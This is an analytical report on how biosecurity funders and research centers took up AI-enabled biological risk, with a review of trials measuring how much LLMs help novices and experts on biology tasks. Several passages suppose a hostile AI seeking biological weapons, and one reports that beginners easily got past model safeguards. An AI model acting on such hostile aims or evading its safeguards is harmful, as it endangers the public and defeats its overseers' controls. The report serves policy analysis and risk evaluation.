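Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that when he worked at an existential-risk institute in Oxford, everyone was focused on AI and very few people on biosecurity, which was partly why biosecurity attracted him. He thought that fewer than 100 people worldwide worked full-time on strategies for the worst biological catastrophes. He also thought there were concrete ways to reduce the biological risk, while it was much less clear to him which AI interventions would succeed.

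He also argued that AI risk was at most about ten times as important as biological risk. His numbers only partly support this. He put the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1% to 3% and compared it with an illustrative 30% chance of extinction from AI, which makes AI risk 10 to 30 times as important. That is within the range of 10 to 100 that he and Alley had given in 2022. His case therefore relies mostly on neglect and tractability. *Open Philanthropy's Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness*, a team hiring post from the same period, similarly acknowledged that AI risks "may be larger" but called the biological strategy clearer and probably more tractable.

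Wiblin had expected Snyder-Beattie to say he chose his career because biological and AI risks are connected. Snyder-Beattie readily agreed that they are, but he had given a different reason. When Wiblin asked whether progress in AI had set the plan's timetable of about two and a half years, Snyder-Beattie answered "Possibly." He thought the work could be done in that time anyway, and that even a 10% chance of AI speeding up weapons development was a reason to hurry.

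Wiblin also objected that these preparations would be pointless if very powerful AI arrives soon. An AI that shares human interests would devise better defenses than people can, and a stockpile of masks wouldn't save anyone from a hostile one. Snyder-Beattie replied that the future might fall somewhere between these cases. AI helps most with tasks that mainly involve information, so it might speed up the design of a pathogen more than the manufacture of masks and filters. A hostile AI that was not yet overwhelmingly powerful might also gamble on biological weapons before stronger rivals appeared, and visible defenses would make that gamble less attractive. This argument makes AI a reason to buy respirators sooner, though he would want the same respirators against a human attacker.

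He was also recruiting, and when Wiblin asked whether he might be biased in favor of people entering his own field, he again answered "Possibly." Still, he told listeners that biosecurity might be the better place to work, which the head of a program absorbed by the AI cause would be unlikely to do.

### The 2026 call for proposals

AI was much more prominent the following spring. When it announced a call for biosecurity proposals, Coefficient Giving (2026) described two ways AI could add to existential risk. AI could make novel biological weapons easier for people to develop, and AI systems might themselves use biotechnology to do harm. Coefficient Giving treated mirror bacteria as a separate danger that even well-meaning scientists could create. It said these problems felt increasingly urgent and that its team wanted to "spend more and spend faster as a result". The announcement directly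 attributes the growth in biosecurity spending to these perceived threats, but it doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of mirror bacteria.

Coefficient Giving sorted the work it most wanted into four categories. Transmission suppression covers measures that stop pathogens reaching people, such as respirators, air filters and disinfection. Technical safeguards and governance are meant to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. Policy and advocacy includes campaigns for government stockpiles and for laws on synthesis screening. Field-building covers fellowships, training, events and journalism.

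For each category, the call lists example projects the team might fund. Counting them is a crude measure of how much of the program depends on AI.

| Category | Examples | Mention AI | Mention mirror bacteria or mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission suppression | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Technical safeguards and governance | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Policy and advocacy | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Field-building | 5 | 0 | 1 |
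| Total | 28 | 8 | 4 |

Of the eight examples that mention AI, six would have no purpose without it. Another would use AI to fix weaknesses in defenses such as synthesis screening, and the last is a set of policy frameworks covering both AI and mirror biology. The examples are hypothetical, and the count doesn't measure spending, since a national stockpile of respirators could cost far more than all the AI studies together.

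The strategy documents show where AI changed the program. For masks and clean air, it has mainly added a reason for urgency. The projects to suppress transmission include filters made from household textiles, a cheap device that measures particles inside a respirator, and nasal sprays that might reduce the amount of virus in the upper airway, all of which would be useful in a bad influenza season.

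For safeguards, AI changed the work itself as well as the justification for it. Within AIxBio, Coefficient Giving is mainly interested in evaluations "credible enough to unambiguously prompt action if they trigger", meaning that a company or government could not easily dismiss the results. One example is a test of whether AI can help experts with novel dangerous pathogens, where earlier studies had looked at novices. The team also wants safeguards that remain effective as AI gets better at coding, and people to attack those safeguards to find their weaknesses. Other examples include better classifiers for detecting dangerous requests to an AI system, and research on how quickly freely downloadable models are catching up with the best ones on specific bioweapon capabilities. Snyder-Beattie and Alley proposed nothing like this in 2022, and none of it would make sense if AI posed no biological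 threat.

The call also lists "terrorists, states, or AI agents" as possible acquirers of biological weapons. An AI agent is a system that can carry out a series of actions with little human direction, so this goes beyond the worry that a chatbot might advise a terrorist. But the seven examples in the safeguards category mostly deal with people misusing AI systems, and none is specifically about an AI that seeks weapons for its own purposes.

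*Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship*, an essay that draws on the thinking of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, describes the role of AI more cautiously. It says catastrophic biological risk is mostly engineered and "possibly growing because of AI".

### What fell outside the core

Coefficient Giving also listed six areas that it was "much less likely to fund":

- intelligence-gathering against people who might use biological weapons
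- metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, and other ways to detect unknown pathogens
- rapid, affordable diagnostics
- germicidal ultraviolet light, including far-UVC
- protection against threats to agriculture
- medical countermeasures that work against many pathogens or can be adapted quickly

Snyder-Beattie's four pillars include detection and medical countermeasures, and he gives ultraviolet light as one option for biohardening. The call still refers applicants to his essay and interview for the team's top priorities. The 2025 hiring post had listed metagenomic sequencing and medical countermeasures among the areas where the team was excited to see more work, with the intersection of AI and biology last.

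Coefficient Giving gives no reason for the list in the call. Snyder-Beattie had commented on several of the areas in the 2025 interview. He said that ultraviolet light belonged in a longer-term plan because nobody could install it everywhere within two years. He also said that rapid design of new drugs could not happen in two and a half years, and that a wide community already worked on the underlying science. On agriculture, he said one of his researchers had concluded that the United States could feed its population for 500 years without crops, using bacteria that live on natural gas. These remarks came before the call, and he did not offer them as reasons for excluding anything. In the same interview he praised the sequencing work and said it needed more people. Saying that AI projects pushed detection and medical countermeasures out of the core would be a guess.

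The boundary is also not strict. In the policy area, the team still wanted advocates to press governments for sustained funding of pathogen-agnostic detection. It named Blueprint Biosecurity, whose work includes far-UVC, as an example of its past support for transmission suppression. It also invited outstanding proposals in all six areas.

### Mirror bacteria

The attention to mirror bacteria is the best evidence that AI was not the only thing changing the program. Wiblin said in August 2025 that the subject had come to people's attention within the previous year. In the same interview, Snyder-Beattie said that the bacteria might infect animals and perhaps plants as well as people, because most immune systems would have the same trouble recognizing them. They could also persist in soil and dust. He put the chance that a release would be catastrophic at more than 10% but not more than 80%,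 and stressed how uncertain this was.

He had previously thought there was a 1% to 2% chance of human extinction from mirror bacteria. Most of the scientists who once hoped to build them had since turned against the idea, and he believed this had reduced the risk by a factor of two to four, perhaps to 0.25%. That figure uses the most optimistic combination of his numbers, and the other combinations give results of up to 1%.

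Mirror bacteria affected the design of the defenses more than AI did. Snyder-Beattie thought protective equipment might be nearly enough for a while in an outbreak that spreads only between people, because they could safely take their masks off at home. If the pathogen is in the soil and blows in through the window, they also need filtered buildings. Coefficient Giving gave the same reason in its call, saying its work on masks and clean air should provide resilience both to respiratory pandemics and to pathogens that are pervasive in the environment.

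Concerns about mirror bacteria and AI overlap. Snyder-Beattie worried that scientists might stop just short of making a mirror bacterium, and that AI could later help someone take the remaining steps. But the immediate policy question is which experiments scientists should agree not to do, and they would face that question even without AI.

### From documents to grants

The essay's four pillars leave out most of the program's spending, including some of its AI work. They cover what to do if prevention fails, but when Wiblin asked Snyder-Beattie in 2025 whether most of his budget went to prevention, he said yes and mentioned synthesis screening and guardrails on AI models.

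Calls for proposals are also a limited guide to how funders spend their money. Snyder-Beattie said that his team made very few of its grants by reading applications, and that grantmakers mostly looked for people to do the work they wanted done. Coefficient Giving described the 2026 call as a new initiative, so applications may have become more important since then. The call is firm evidence of what the team told outsiders it wanted, but much weaker evidence of how the team divided its money, and it doesn't show whether applicants rewrote existing projects to mention AI.

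### Shared leadership and a second funder

Emily Oehlsen has led Coefficient Giving's grantmaking on both AI safety and biosecurity since about early 2025. According to her staff biography, she is the organization's president and previously led its work on global health and farm animal welfare. Before joining in 2021, she worked at several companies, including the AI company DeepMind.

Having one leader makes it easier for the AI side's urgency to affect biosecurity decisions. In the 2026 post with the spending totals, Oehlsen tied that urgency to rapid progress in AI. But Snyder-Beattie still runs the biosecurity program, and Coefficient Giving has moved decisions closer to the staff who investigate grants. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. This arrangement does not show that anyone has overruled the biosecurity staff.

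The donor adviser Founders Pledge took a similar position on AI. *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks* presents deliberately engineered pandemics as the main danger and AI as one of the technologies making it worse. In it, Founders Pledge asks donors to fund "threat agnostic" measures, recommends SecureBio and the International Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative for Science, and promises to investigate germicidal ultraviolet light, which Coefficient Giving later left outside its core. The resemblance is not very surprising, since Snyder-Beattie contributed a review to the Founders Pledge guide, and Christian Ruhl, who wrote the announcement as head of Founders Pledge's work on global catastrophic risks, now works on Snyder-Beattie's team.

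## What the research centers published

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security began publishing regularly on AI in late 2023, and much of its early AI work answered questions from the US government. Such questions, along with the influence of funders, may help explain why biosecurity centers turned toward AI. This explanation fits NTI less well, because NTI proposed its main AI project itself. Both organizations added AI to their programs on outbreaks, treaties and laboratory safety, and have mostly continued that earlier work.

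### The count at Johns Hopkins

In July 2026, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *AIxBio* page listed 29 items.

| Year | Policy documents | Papers, articles and preprints | News items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (from November) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2024 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| 2025 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 2026 (to July) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 13 | 12 | 4 | 29 |

Some entries on the page cover the same work. An article on how AI could strengthen health security appears under both August 2024 and February 2026. The page also lists a preprint alongside a two-page summary of it, and a reply to the congressional biotechnology commission alongside a news item about the reply. Counting each pair as one work leaves 26.

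The jump in 2024 is large enough to remain after this correction, but the drop in 2025 may not mean much. At least one reply from 2025 is missing from the page, and by July 2026 the center had published almost as many items that year as in all of 2025.

The starting date is also a little uncertain. The earliest item is the center director's November 2023 testimony about AI in health care, which is only loosely related to biological weapons. The next is from December, when the center published findings from its meeting with leading AI companies, executive branch officials and biosecurity experts, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center News*.

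### Officials asked about AI

Nine of the 13 policy documents are replies to government bodies, eight to requests for comment and one to a report by the biotechnology commission. The requests covered models that anyone can download, ways to manage the misuse of powerful models, safety tests for chemical and biological models, and an Energy Department plan to use AI in science. Of the other four, two explain government policies on AI, one is the director's testimony, and one summarizes the center's research.

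The order in which the work appeared supports the idea that government demand came first. A copy of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *AIxBio* page from about June 2024 listed three replies, the testimony and three news items, but no research papers yet. It also linked to 11 documents from governments and international bodies, including the White House's October 2023 executive order on AI. One news item was about the center's advice to the US standards agency on carrying out that order.

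The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security already answered officials as a normal part of its work. A portion of its *Publications* list covering 2023 has 18 titles, none of them about AI. Three are replies to Congress, two about renewing the main US pandemic preparedness law and one about reforming the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. When the government's questions changed, the center's replies would have changed even if its staff had ranked the threats as before.

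A request for comment doesn't oblige anyone to answer. A center needs staff with the time and AI knowledge to write a useful reply. Open Philanthropy had funded some of the Johns Hopkins center's work since before ChatGPT, so funders may have made it possible for the center to answer questions that the government chose. The center may also have helped create the demand for its replies, since it brought officials and AI companies together in 2023, before it sent most of them.

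The pattern in 2026 is harder to explain by government demand alone. The page lists six replies from 2024, three from 2025 and none from the first half of 2026. With a 2024 reply that appears only as a news item and the missing one from 2025, the totals are seven, four and none. Meanwhile, the number of research papers and articles rose from two in 2025 to six in 2026. The center seems to have written about AI at first mostly when officials asked, then developed a research program that did not depend on their requests. However, journal articles take time to appear, and some of this research may have started in response to the earlier consultations.

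Governments also attached the AI label to older biosecurity policies, so a specialist in synthesis screening could publish something with "AI" in the title without changing subject. *Biosecurity 2026* (Graham, Keay and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the three recommendations in the biosecurity section of the US AI Action Plan of July 2025. Two are about DNA synthesis. One would make federally funded institutions buy from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and the other would help suppliers share information about suspicious customers. Only the third, on national security evaluations, is about testing AI models. The Johns Hopkins center's guide to the plan's biosecurity provisions, published in August 2025, is one of the 29 AI items.

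### AI's share of the output

No reliable figure exists for AI's share of the center's publications because the total number of publications isn't stable. The center's list had 464 entries in September 2024 and 349 in mid-2025, so the center must have removed or reclassified some of them.

Only a minority of the recent titles on the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Publications* list were about AI. The September 2024 copy had four out of 15, and the mid-2025 copy had one out of ten. Four of those five AI titles were replies to government bodies. The samples are so small that one more AI title would have doubled the 2025 share.

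The center also kept publishing on other subjects. In 2023 it wrote about contact tracing, clean indoor air, diagnostic tests and mpox. In 2024 it wrote about contact tracing again, as well as reusable respirators, the proposed pandemic agreement, and how health departments can build trust. Its biosecurity dialogue with Southeast Asian countries met in the Philippines in 2023 and Singapore in 2024. Its mid-2025 publications include a study of which viral families could cause pandemics and a proposal to stockpile drugs that adjust the immune response and might help against many different threats.

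By 2026 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had six focus areas, and its *Focus Areas* page mentions AI in the description of just one, on opportunities and risks in the life sciences. The center also continued to run projects on outbreak response, respiratory protection, health rumors and diseases that pass between animals and people. It isn't clear whether it stopped any work to make room for AI. Publication lists show new work much better than they show what was discontinued, especially when a list can shrink by more than 100 entries.

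Counting titles has other problems. A brief letter to an agency counts as much as a research article that took a year, and neither shows how many people worked on it or who paid them. The counts also don't show whether the AI publications were about threats.

Judging by their titles, three of the six items from 2026 on the center's AIxBio page are mainly about defense: one on AI and medical countermeasures, one on opportunities to strengthen health security, and one on US genomic surveillance, which uses genetic sequencing to track pathogens. The other three concern the governance of biological data and the review of research that could be misused. The center also lists the countermeasures paper under preparedness and the surveillance paper under infectious diseases. A search for "AI" in titles would miss the surveillance paper, while a count of the AIxBio page would include it as part of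 a turn toward AI threats.

### NTI's own proposal

NTI recommended an international forum in its report *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* and acted on that recommendation by setting one up in 2024. Participants at the first meeting agreed that there was no global platform for coordinating work on AI and biological risk. NTI was trying to fill that gap, which suggests that government requests were not the only reason biosecurity centers took up AI.

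NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* page lists members from Google DeepMind, RAND and the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, as well as Claire Qureshi of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and specialists from countries including China, India and Jordan. In June 2025 the forum's work led to a public statement on AI and biological risk with more than 35 signatories. NTI has since published regular scans of new AI tools. Like Johns Hopkins, it also responded to the US government's request for advice on the AI Action Plan.

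The forum's technical groups worked on biological design tools and risk assessment. NTI later started another group, on evaluation practice, with Concordia AI, an AI safety organization. SecureBio provided technical advice for that group. Separately, NTI's *2024 Impact Report* describes a study of guardrails for AI design tools.

NTI's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) shows how AI fits into the rest of the program. At the Munich Security Conference in 2025, NTI ran an exercise for senior officials and technologists in which extremists used AI to engineer a highly transmissible virus. Participants judged such misuse a plausible near-term risk. NTI and two partners also held a roundtable there, not specifically about AI, on giving young people and countries in the Global South a larger role in pandemic preparedness.

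NTI also continued its work on the Biological Weapons Convention. In August 2025, as countries returned to the old problem of verifying compliance, it offered them proposals for making biological research more transparent. Alongside the proposals, it began a pilot project that uses AI to search public information for signs of illicit weapons work. The pilot counts as an AI project, but its purpose is treaty enforcement, and people wanted better ways to detect violations long before language models existed.

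Other work had even less to do with AI. In 2024, NTI and the vaccine coalition CEPI created a compact that commits research funders to consider biosafety and biosecurity when they award grants. In 2025, NTI followed it with a forum for funders such as Wellcome and the Gates Foundation, and with a three-step guide to assessing the risks of research proposals. NTI's competition for young biosecurity specialists that year was about what should count as a biological weapon.

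NTI's existing dialogue with Chinese experts expanded to include AI but kept its original subject. In 2025, at the dialogue's first in-person meeting since 2018, participants discussed AI alongside DNA synthesis and mirror life. Their joint statement called for mandatory synthesis screening and standards for overseeing risky research. The screening recommendation would make sense with or without AI. NTI had already invested in broader international safeguards by launching the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Geneva organization that develops biosecurity norms and tools, as NTI's *Our Impact* describes.

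The Global Health Security Index, which NTI and Johns Hopkins use to assess countries' preparedness, is the only project that shows a possible sign of having lapsed. NTI's biosecurity overview, published in its *AIxBio Global Forum* material, still uses the index's 2021 average of 38.9 out of 100. The overview puts the forum ahead of projects on African preparedness, weapons norms and research funding. The old score doesn't establish that NTI has abandoned the index, much less that it did so because of AI.

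Funders also had some influence here. In the 2025 report, NTI's president thanked Coefficient Giving and several other donors. But the breadth of NTI's work suggests that its agenda wasn't simply set by a funder concerned about AI.

### Specialist work at smaller organizations

In 2025, SecureBio moved its AI work from one-off evaluations to a set of related products, including tools that companies can use in their safety systems and tests of AI agents. Its best-known product tests whether AI can solve practical virology problems. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* also describes a national security briefing, a presentation to export-control policymakers, and a briefing for staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

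These briefings make it harder to attribute the shift to government demand alone. Officials may have asked SecureBio for help, but SecureBio was also trying to make its results useful to them, and each successful briefing could lead to more questions. SecureBio also continued its older work on detecting pathogens through the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which operated alongside the AI team with its own grants.

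The clearest change at Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience is the job of AI–Biosecurity Policy Manager, which Richard Moulange held when 80,000 Hours interviewed him. Moulange, who has a doctorate in biostatistical machine learning, said that he and his colleagues had identified practical laboratory knowledge as an important barrier to making biological weapons. His title shows that the centre wanted a specialist in AI and biology, but not whether the post was additional or whether somebody else's work on outbreaks ended.

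The interview is another example of how closely connected this group is. Its host, Rob Wiblin, disclosed that his wife works with Moulange and had coauthored some of the papers they were discussing.

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute is the only organization in the group that stopped altogether. It closed in April 2024, after its university faculty had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020. The freeze came well before ChatGPT, so the turn toward AI probably doesn't explain the loss of its biosecurity program.

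### When an AI funder pays for the report

The strongest evidence that a funder influenced a publication comes from outside the core group. In June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington policy organization, held a roundtable on AI and biology for more than 50 experts. The Future of Life Institute helped organize the event and paid for both it and the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). Hamza Chaudhry, an employee of the institute, wrote one of the three background papers. The report belongs to a larger FAS series on how AI affects global risks, so it was meant to cover AI from the start.

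The funded report was not uniformly alarming. Chaudhry's paper said that early tests had found little benefit from chatbots for people planning biological attacks, and it warned against both complacency and hyperbole. The report's conclusion says that many of the most serious possibilities "remain speculative". FAS states that the authors' views are not necessarily those of the funder.

The influence is clearer in the recommendations. Participants argued for several layers of defense and thought the most practical ones, such as synthesis screening, were currently outside the AI models. They also wanted better detection and preparedness, which would reduce the harm from many kinds of outbreak. They discussed BioWatch, a US program meant to detect biological attacks in cities. It had lost people's trust because natural microbes often set off false alarms, an old biosecurity problem unrelated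 to chatbots.

Yet four of the report's five policy options are specifically about AI: testing models, funding research on the risk, restricting access to some capabilities, and coordinating the government agencies responsible. The fifth is synthesis screening. None is a proposal to improve outbreak detection or general preparedness. That is unsurprising for a roundtable about AI, and it doesn't show that FAS changed its views to please anyone. But a funder can change which recommendations reach Congress by choosing the subject of a meeting. Staff from two congressional offices attended the roundtable, along with officials from the biotechnology commission.

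FAS's biological work is still part of a program on global risks that includes nuclear war, natural pandemics and asteroids. The AI report is evidence that the program added a project, but not that it dropped its older subjects.

### AI as the sixteenth priority

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense made a similar addition to *The Apollo Program for Biodefense*, its 2021 plan for technologies to protect against biological threats from any source. The plan had fifteen priorities, including widespread genetic sequencing and digital surveillance of pathogens. The commission's July 2026 update, *Artificial Intelligence*, keeps all fifteen and adds AI as the sixteenth. It describes AI as both a new danger and a way to make the other technologies work better.

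The commission puts the topic sixteenth on its list but describes it in strong terms, writing that AI "fundamentally transforms the biological threat landscape". It cites advances in language models and design tools, and recent evidence that redesigned proteins could get past DNA screening. It also complains that no federal rule requires companies to assess biological risks before releasing a model.

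But much of the money it asks for would pay for defense. Of its six areas for investment, three mainly use AI for established biodefense jobs rather than address threats from AI: spotting unusual outbreaks, developing diagnostics and treatments, and working out where a pathogen came from. Two would deal more directly with AI misuse, by making AI-generated sequences traceable and by testing models before release. The last is better screening and monitoring of DNA suppliers and automated laboratories.

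The commission drew on AI companies for some of the material in its update. Three of the update's seven endnotes cite OpenAI publications or an open letter by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and others supporting mandatory synthesis screening. One of the OpenAI publications, the biodefense plan, came out in June 2026, on the day of the commission's public meeting about AI. These citations don't show that OpenAI persuaded the commission to add the priority.

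The risks of combining AI with biotechnology had already been discussed when the commission wrote its original plan. The update cites a 2020 article on them by John O'Brien and Cassidy Nelson, published in *Health Security*, a journal that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security offers as one of its own resources. Specialists had therefore begun to assess the risk more than two years before ChatGPT, but the commission did not give AI its own place among its technology priorities until 2026.

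Biosecurity specialists elsewhere did not always organize their work around AI. In March 2026, the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory held a biosecurity workshop with nine panels on subjects such as hostile states, terrorism, outbreaks and public health. None of the panel titles mentioned AI, but the reading list that Graham and colleagues prepared for the workshop included the AI Action Plan and articles about how AI might affect biological warfare.

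## What experiments found about AI and biological threats

When funders and research centers took up AI-enabled biological threats in 2023, no published controlled experiment had shown that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The case for doing so rested on a forecast of how the models would develop. The first controlled experiments came out in January 2024 and found no significant benefit from using AI. Stronger evidence arrived in 2025 and 2026, but most of it comes from written tests and from skilled people working on paper.

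### Attack plans on paper

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, RAND researchers Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether LLMs helped people plan an attack. They formed 12 teams of three, and each team played attackers in one of four fictional scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had an LLM from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan.

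Four biologists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers combined the biological and operational scores with a geometric mean, which gives a lower result than an ordinary average when one score is much lower than the other. One plan scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, so its overall score was 2.37 instead of 2.88.

Plans from teams with an LLM scored an average of 3.30, and plans from teams without one averaged 3.52. If LLMs made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. No plan scored in the range the researchers called satisfactory.

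The comparison group produced only four plans, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. A team's skills seemed to matter more than access to an LLM. Of three extra teams outside the main comparison, the two with little knowledge of biology or LLMs had the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15. The third, a team of LLM specialists, had the highest, but its chat logs suggested that the model was not the reason. One of the two LLMs also refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet, so the result reflects the safeguards of 2023 as well as the models' capabilities.

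Mouton and colleagues found that the worrying answers they got generally matched information already online. Jasper Götting of SecureBio countered in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* by contrasting getting a complete answer to a typed question with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". That seems to describe using a chatbot accurately, but the convenience did not produce better plans in RAND's exercise.

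The same month, OpenAI published a similar study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) warned against treating these early studies as conclusive and thought they were more useful as a guide to designing better ones.

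### The virology test

A written test, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, had more influence. Its 322 questions, often accompanied by a photograph, are about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts took portions of the test and averaged 22%. They scored this low even though they saw only questions in areas where they claimed expertise, as Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told 80,000 Hours.

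Moulange said that questions on the test often have about ten possible answers, of which one to five are correct, and that a person has to pick out all the correct ones to get the mark. There are 637 ways to choose one to five answers out of ten, so guessing rarely works. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 45% in early 2025, twice the experts' average. The best teams of experts scored about 40%, according to Moulange. By early 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, according to the Hindustan Times.

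SecureBio designed the test to measure tacit knowledge, long the main reason for doubting that a chatbot could help much. The test can't measure manual skill, as Moulange acknowledged. The questions also make the task easier for the model, because each one states that something has gone wrong and supplies the relevant facts. A beginner may not notice the problem or know which facts to report.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities gave beginners eight sets of biosecurity-related problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting relevant information despite the models' safeguards.

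On the virology test, the beginners with LLMs scored 28%, above the specialists' 22% but only about half of what the latest models scored by themselves. Zhang found the same pattern on many of the other tasks and concluded that people were not getting the best available help from the models.

### Beginners in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading LLMs of mid-2025, running without their safety classifiers, and 76 to have access to only the internet.

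In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. They received safety training but no protocols, and they had to work out which materials to ask for. The assessors did not know who had used an LLM.

Four people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the results are compatible with LLMs cutting a beginner's chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

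So few people finished that the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive.

People with LLMs also tended to get further before they failed. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference falls just short of statistical significance, but it is significant if people who missed more than four sessions are excluded.

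By the end, the LLM users were less confident that the models were helping them than they had been in the second week, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. SecureBio and RAND later analyzed the transcripts and, according to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire, found that the LLMs often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding the beginners back. This makes the result less reassuring about future models, because a better model could correct the advice.

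The virology test measures how well a model answers well-prepared questions, while the trial by Hong and colleagues measured what beginners manage to do with a model, which also depends on asking good questions, spotting wrong answers and carrying out delicate work for weeks. Zhang's study included the human user but not the physical work. The 95% interval in Zhang's study starts at 2.63, almost exactly where the interval for the typical laboratory task ends. The outcomes are too different for a strict comparison, but they suggest that LLMs help beginners more with desk work than with laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

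### Experts and Moulange's objection

AI companies have also run their own trials, often with experts. Anthropic publishes its results in system cards, which describe how it tested a model. Moulange summarized the trend for 80,000 Hours. In early 2025, biologists with doctorates who used Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better on a written task than colleagues without the model. Those who used Claude Opus 4 did noticeably better, and those who used Opus 4.5, at the end of 2025, did much better. Anthropic put the improvement with Opus 4.5 at 1.97 times. Moulange said this almost breached the company's danger threshold, though he also remembered the point on the graph as just above the line.

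In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial in which experts with the model earned 64% of the available marks and experts with only the internet earned 37%. The difference was statistically significant, but the assessors considered none of the plans fully workable. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached the company's CB-2 threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

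Anthropic designs these trials, sets the thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them. It has a commercial reason to conclude that a model is safe enough to release, and perhaps some reason to make its models sound powerful. The samples are also small. Even so, the results are the best public evidence about people who already have relevant skills.

Moulange thinks those are the people to worry about. Many companies' safety rules have centered on whether a model could help a novice make a known biological threat. He suspects companies chose novices partly because undergraduates are numerous and cheap to recruit. In 2024 he and his colleagues had argued that AI would most help people and groups with intermediate skills. They reasoned that the least skilled would fail even with AI, and that the most capable state programs could already do terrible things without it. He compared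 this to coding assistants, which help software engineers more than people who have never programmed.

His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, described the argument as an S-shaped curve, with expertise along the bottom and the chance of success up the side. Advice helps people in the middle a lot but does little for those at either end. For a harder project the curve moves to the right, so only the most skilled groups would benefit. Moulange agreed.

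The danger added by each group also depends on how many of its members attempt an attack. Suppose the curve is a standard logistic curve and an AI system moves everyone one unit to the right. A semi-expert's chance of success then rises from 50% to 73%, a gain of about 23 percentage points. A novice's rises from 0.7% to 1.8%, a gain of only about one point, though this is a larger relative increase (2.7-fold, compared with 1.5-fold for the semi-expert). In this example, AI would add more successful attacks by novices than by semi-experts if more than about 20 times as many novices made an attempt. Transformer quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a similar worry, the danger of giving intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people", who he fears may be numerous.

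The trials don't resolve this disagreement either. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much LLMs helped with growing cells, but nearly all their participants had very little experience, so the comparison is almost no evidence about people with doctorates. The evidence about experts comes from written plans, and the work with beginners shows that much of an advantage on paper can disappear in a laboratory. Experts might plausibly lose less of it, because they can recognize bad advice and already know how to do the physical work, but no published laboratory trial seems to have tested this.

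Moulange also pointed out that companies had tightened their safeguards without definite proof that novices benefit. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all did so in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training. Being unable to rule out a danger is a sensible reason to take precautions, but it shouldn't count as a finding that the danger exists.

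### Designed genomes

A separate question is whether biological design tools can produce something that skilled scientists could not easily have made without them. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that they had used the AI tools Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, 16 of the designs became working viruses that killed their target bacteria.

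Moulange told 80,000 Hours that using AI to design viral genomes was a step change. A genome is harder to design than a single protein because many parts have to work together. He said the most novel design differed by about 7% from any known virus, and that some designs worked better than the best natural viruses.

The experiment supports the general worry that design tools will do more than copy nature. It is much weaker evidence about viruses that infect people. Bacteriophages have small genomes and can't infect humans, and researchers can quickly see in a dish whether a design kills bacteria. They can't test in a dish how well a virus would spread between people, because that depends on immune systems and human contact as well as on the virus's genes. Moulange himself said the achievement belonged to a very narrow area of biology, and that tools that predict what a sequence will do, rather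 than the shape of the protein it encodes, exist only as prototypes.

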